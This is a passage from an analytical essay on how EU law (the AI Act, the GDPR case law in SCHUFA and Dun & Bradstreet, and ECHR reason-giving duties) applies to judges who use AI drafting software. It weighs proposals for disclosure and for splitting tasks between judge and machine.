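The category also depends on the purpose the provider intended, and OpenAI did not build ChatGPT for judges. Under Article 25, anyone who repurposes a general system for a high-risk use can become its provider and take on all of a provider's duties. That could apply to a court that adopts a chatbot for drafting. Treating a single judge in Padilla's position as a software provider would be strange, but the Act's wording doesn't clearly exclude it.

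The guidelines are still a draft. Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?* reports that sixteen arbitral institutions objected to them in July, partly because the guidelines could obscure who is accountable when an institution administers a case and a tribunal decides it. Courts have a similar difficulty, because the administration buys the software and an independent judge uses it.

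### What the judge must be able to understand

Under Article 13, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for its deployer, the person or body that uses it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and foreseeable risks and, "where applicable", include information that helps the deployer explain or interpret the output. The provider of an LLM can argue that this qualifier excuses it from explaining outputs, because nobody can explain why the model wrote a particular sentence.

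The instructions could still be useful. If they stated that the software misses a relevant document in 2 percent of short files and 9 percent of files longer than 50 pages, the judge would know which files to search herself. This would help her more than an account of how the model generates its text.

Article 14 comes closer than any other rule discussed here to a duty of comprehension. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Because the interpretation must be correct, a judge who feels well informed but misreads the output does not meet the standard.

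It is fairly clear how to interpret a risk score correctly. The judge has to know that in her county a 4 means a 30 percent chance of a missed hearing, not that the defendant will probably miss it. For a draft ruling, a more useful reading of Article 14 is that she must know how reliable the draft's statements are. She should know, for example, that the system may have written "the lender brought the claim within that period" because it was a likely sentence, without calculating the dates. If she only had to understand that the lender wins, Article 14 would be pointless for drafts, because they are in ordinary legal language.

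Even on that reading, the duty has a weakness, because neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires anyone to count how many wrong drafts the judges catch. Article 14 requires the provider to make correct interpretation possible, and Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A system that linked every date to its page would do much to meet Article 14 even if nobody opened the links. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak protection, because it may do nothing against anchoring.

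These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July, moved the date for systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, gives the lack of technical standards as one reason for the delay. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Providers therefore have no official standard yet for what makes an output interpretable.

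A court that already uses drafting software may have longer to comply. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the high-risk rules will apply to systems already in service only if their design changes significantly, and it is unclear how the new dates affect public authorities. If a vendor regularly replaces the language model in its product, that might count as a significant change.

The AI literacy rule in Article 4 covers all AI systems, including ordinary chatbots. It has applied since February 2025, as the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* notes. It originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The Omnibus also changed this article. Tech Jacks Solutions reported in May, before the final text existed, that negotiators had softened the duty from ensuring literacy to taking measures to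 support it. If the final text follows that agreement, a court now has to help its judges learn but does not have to ensure they reach any particular level of literacy.

The original wording did not define a sufficient level either, so the practical difference may be small. Under both versions, a court can cite the courses it has run as evidence of compliance. The trial in Pakistan showed that a course can change what judges ask an AI to do, but it did not measure whether they caught more errors.

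### Two people with bad credit scores

The Court of Justice of the European Union has issued two important rulings on explanations, both about credit scores. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and the general method but kept the factors and their weights secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

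This argument mattered because Article 22 of the GDPR concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. The Court held that calculating the score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when granting or refusing the loan. Otherwise nobody would owe the applicant an explanation, because SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing and the lender could say it didn't know how the score was calculated.

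In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the GDPR gives such a person "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked. The right exists mainly so that she can contest the decision, so she must be told which of her data were used and how, in terms that a person without technical training can follow.

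Giving her a complex formula or a description of every step in the calculation is not enough, because she could not follow either. The Court suggested that the company could tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests. Eric Loomis had no such procedure in Wisconsin. The Court objected to complexity, so a points table like the PSA's, with a few sentences of explanation, might well be acceptable.

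Both rulings protect the person whom the score affects. They give no right to an explanation to the bank clerk who receives the score, and would give none to a judge who receives a draft. An explanation to a party can still expose an error that the judge missed. Suppose a court told the lender in the debt case, "Your claim is late because the last payment was on 4 December 2018. A payment on or after 10 January 2019 would have made it timely." The lender's lawyer knows the file, so he would immediately look for the receipt, without needing to understand the software. But he would have to receive the explanation before the judgment, as California lawyers receive a tentative ruling, or he would need an appeal.

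One could read *SCHUFA* as covering a judge who signs drafts unread. The lender in that case formally made the final decision, much as she does, and European data protection authorities accept human involvement only if it is meaningful, which requires a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the result. On that reading, a draft that she merely signs would be an automated decision, and the losing party could demand an explanation of it.

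In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) read the GDPR more narrowly. They think its right to an explanation covers only "robot judges" that decide alone, whereas nearly all court software assists a human. Their reading fits how courts describe their systems, but it leaves out cases where a judge approves drafts without reading them. The wider reading is hard to apply because such cases are hard to prove. A high acceptance rate, as with Prometea, may only mean that the drafts were good.

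The wider reading is also odd because it would give a party the right to an explanation of the software only if the judge had not really decided the case. If she had read everything and made up her own mind, the party would have no such right, although the draft might still have influenced her.

### What a litigant can ask under the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act fills part of this gap, because it also covers systems that only assist. It applies when a court bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal effects that a person considers harmful to her fundamental rights. She can then ask for a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the system's role and of the decision's main elements. A reasoned judgment should already give her the main elements, so Article 86 adds the explanation of the system's role, for example that software wrote the first draft and the judge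 replaced its findings on the date of payment.

Metikoš and van Domselaar ask how specific such an explanation has to be. ADELE, a pilot system for judges in Italy and Bulgaria, can predict the outcome of a case but can explain only in general terms how it makes predictions. A general explanation may be enough to describe the system's role, but it does not help a party contest a particular prediction. They also ask whether an explanation must be faithful to what the system did or may be merely plausible. Article 86 does not settle this question, which is urgent for LLMs because they can easily produce a plausible explanation for any result.

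A party first has to find out that the court used AI. Article 50 requires a label on AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A signed judgment probably falls under this exception. Nobody has established how thorough the review has to be, so a judge who corrected only the spelling might also claim the exception.

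### Reasons that answer the decisive argument

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair trial, and the European Court of Human Rights has derived the duty to state reasons from it. *Ruiz Torija v. Spain* (1994) resembles the debt case. A landlord wanted to evict a tenant who ran a bar, and the tenant argued, among other things, that the landlord had sued too late. The Spanish appeal court ordered the eviction without mentioning the time limit. The European Court found a violation because the point could have decided the case, and nobody could tell whether the Spanish judges had rejected it or forgotten it.

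The duty to give reasons is otherwise modest. Judges need to answer only the arguments that could change the result. In *García Ruiz v. Spain* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that an appeal court may simply endorse the lower court's reasons. The Court checks whether a judgment gives adequate reasons and largely leaves national courts to decide whether those reasons are right.

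An LLM's draft can satisfy this duty and still decide the case wrongly. The fluent draft in the debt case stated that the lender had sued within four years and that the defence therefore failed. The claim was in fact 37 days late, but the Strasbourg court might well accept the draft's reasons because, unlike the Spanish judgment, they addressed the decisive argument. A tired judge may be more likely than an LLM to overlook an argument, so drafting software could reduce violations of the duty without changing the number of wrong results.

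According to Metikoš and van Domselaar, the Court had not yet ruled on what Article 6 requires of judges who use AI. They point out that the article also gives the parties a right to see the material the court holds. A party could argue that this includes an AI-written memo. Courts would probably reply that it resembles a clerk's memo, which they normally keep confidential.

### Asking judges to explain the software

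One proposal would extend the duty to state reasons when a judge has used AI. She would have to add a pragmatic explanation of how she used the system and a technical explanation of how it works.

In the pragmatic part, the judge would state which system and version she used, at what stage and why, which passages came from it, and what she did to verify them. She would also disclose her prompts, the system's known weaknesses, and whether the system changed her first view of the case. The technical part would describe the system's design, training data and performance and, where necessary, explain why it produced this particular output.

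Most of the pragmatic part is feasible, and it goes further than the disclosure Padilla made in Colombia. For example, the parties could see that the judge checked page 14 but not page 31, and tell her what she missed. The question about her first view is harder to answer. She can compare her view with the draft if she noted it before opening the draft, but if she read the draft first, she can only guess what she would have decided without it.

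A more basic objection to the technical part is that a judge cannot state technical reasons she does not understand. Few judges could explain how a language model works, and a literacy course won't change that. In practice, the vendor would write a paragraph about the model's architecture and its score on a benchmark, and she would paste it into her judgment. She would then be signing two texts she can't fully verify, the draft and its explanation, though she could at least compare the draft with the file.

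Experts would not solve the whole problem for her, because an engineer's account of why the draft favoured the lender would only be approximate and might be wrong too. The losing party would have to hire another engineer to dispute that account.

Both parts face practical objections. A judge who documents every prompt and check may lose the time the software saved her. Long technical passages can obscure the reasons that decided the case. Every additional statement also gives the losing side something to appeal against. Brazil and Mexico, which already demand more substantial reasons from their judges, have seen many appeals that simply disagree with the reasoning. If the judge has to answer for how the software works, its maker may also find it easier to avoid that responsibility.

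These objections count against putting the technical explanation in each judgment, but the court administration could still publish a single technical statement for each system, with error rates from its own tests and the name of an official who can answer questions about it. The judge would refer to that statement and explain only what she did herself. Some scholars go further and would have courts keep good records instead of explaining individual outputs. If the court kept the prompt, the draft, the pages the software retrieved and the judge's changes, an appeal court could reconstruct what happened even if nobody could explain why the model wrote a given sentence.

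### Giving the judge and the machine separate tasks

Another proposal would avoid much of the problem by dividing the work differently. Article 14 relies on a person to watch over a machine, and people are bad at that because they pay less attention when a system is nearly always right and lose skills they stop using. A judge who reviews drafts for five years may become worse at writing the reasons she is supposed to check. Her signature can also give the public and the court that buys the software false confidence in a system that nobody would allow to decide alone.

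This proposal would give the machine whole tasks that do not need a judge, such as transcribing hearings, anonymising judgments or retrieving documents, and leave the judge those that do, such as weighing evidence and applying the law. Neither would rework the other's reasoning. Most clearly, this would end the practice of having the machine draft a ruling for the judge to correct. Where a task can't be split this way, the legal system would have to decide openly whether the machine or the judge should do it, even if that meant banning AI from the task.

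Narrow tasks help comprehension mainly because a court can test them and give the judge a result she can use. Suppose the software only finds the date of the last payment in debt files. Clerks look up the date by hand in 1,000 old files and find that the software got 985 right, so the judge knows that about 15 dates in 1,000 are wrong. If a claim was filed three years before or after the deadline, a small mistake in the date will not matter much, but if it was filed 37 days late, she should search the file herself. No comparable figure exists for a draft's reasoning as a whole, because a draft can go wrong in too many ways.

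However, this separation does not stop errors in the software's output from affecting the judge's ruling. As with the summaries in Shenzhen, the judge can make every decision herself and still start from a wrong date, and software that retrieves documents still determines which ones she sees.

In the Los Angeles trial, students with the assistant made far fewer errors than students working alone, which is some evidence against strictly separating the tasks of people and machines. But they made only about 15 fewer errors than the assistant by itself, a difference that could be due to chance. A supporter of separate tasks could reply that the court should let the software check the routine requirements by itself and have reviewers spend their time on the 30 or 40 pages the software did not cite.

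That might be an improvement for many debtors, but in Europe it would raise the problem in *SCHUFA* again. If the software's answer on a requirement settled the case, the decision would begin to look automated, and the debtor could demand an explanation. A court could avoid this by having the software find passages and letting the judge decide whether they meet the requirement.

In the supermarket case, the proposal would leave the question of reasonable care entirely to the judge. That protects her from a draft that happens to favour the shop, but it also deprives her of a second opinion after she has made up her mind. A strict separation would forbid both uses, although only the draft presents the machine's reasoning before she has done her own. The program that compares a finished judgment with the file is a reasonable compromise. It could prompt her to check whether she had considered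 the rain, and leave her to decide how much the rain mattered.
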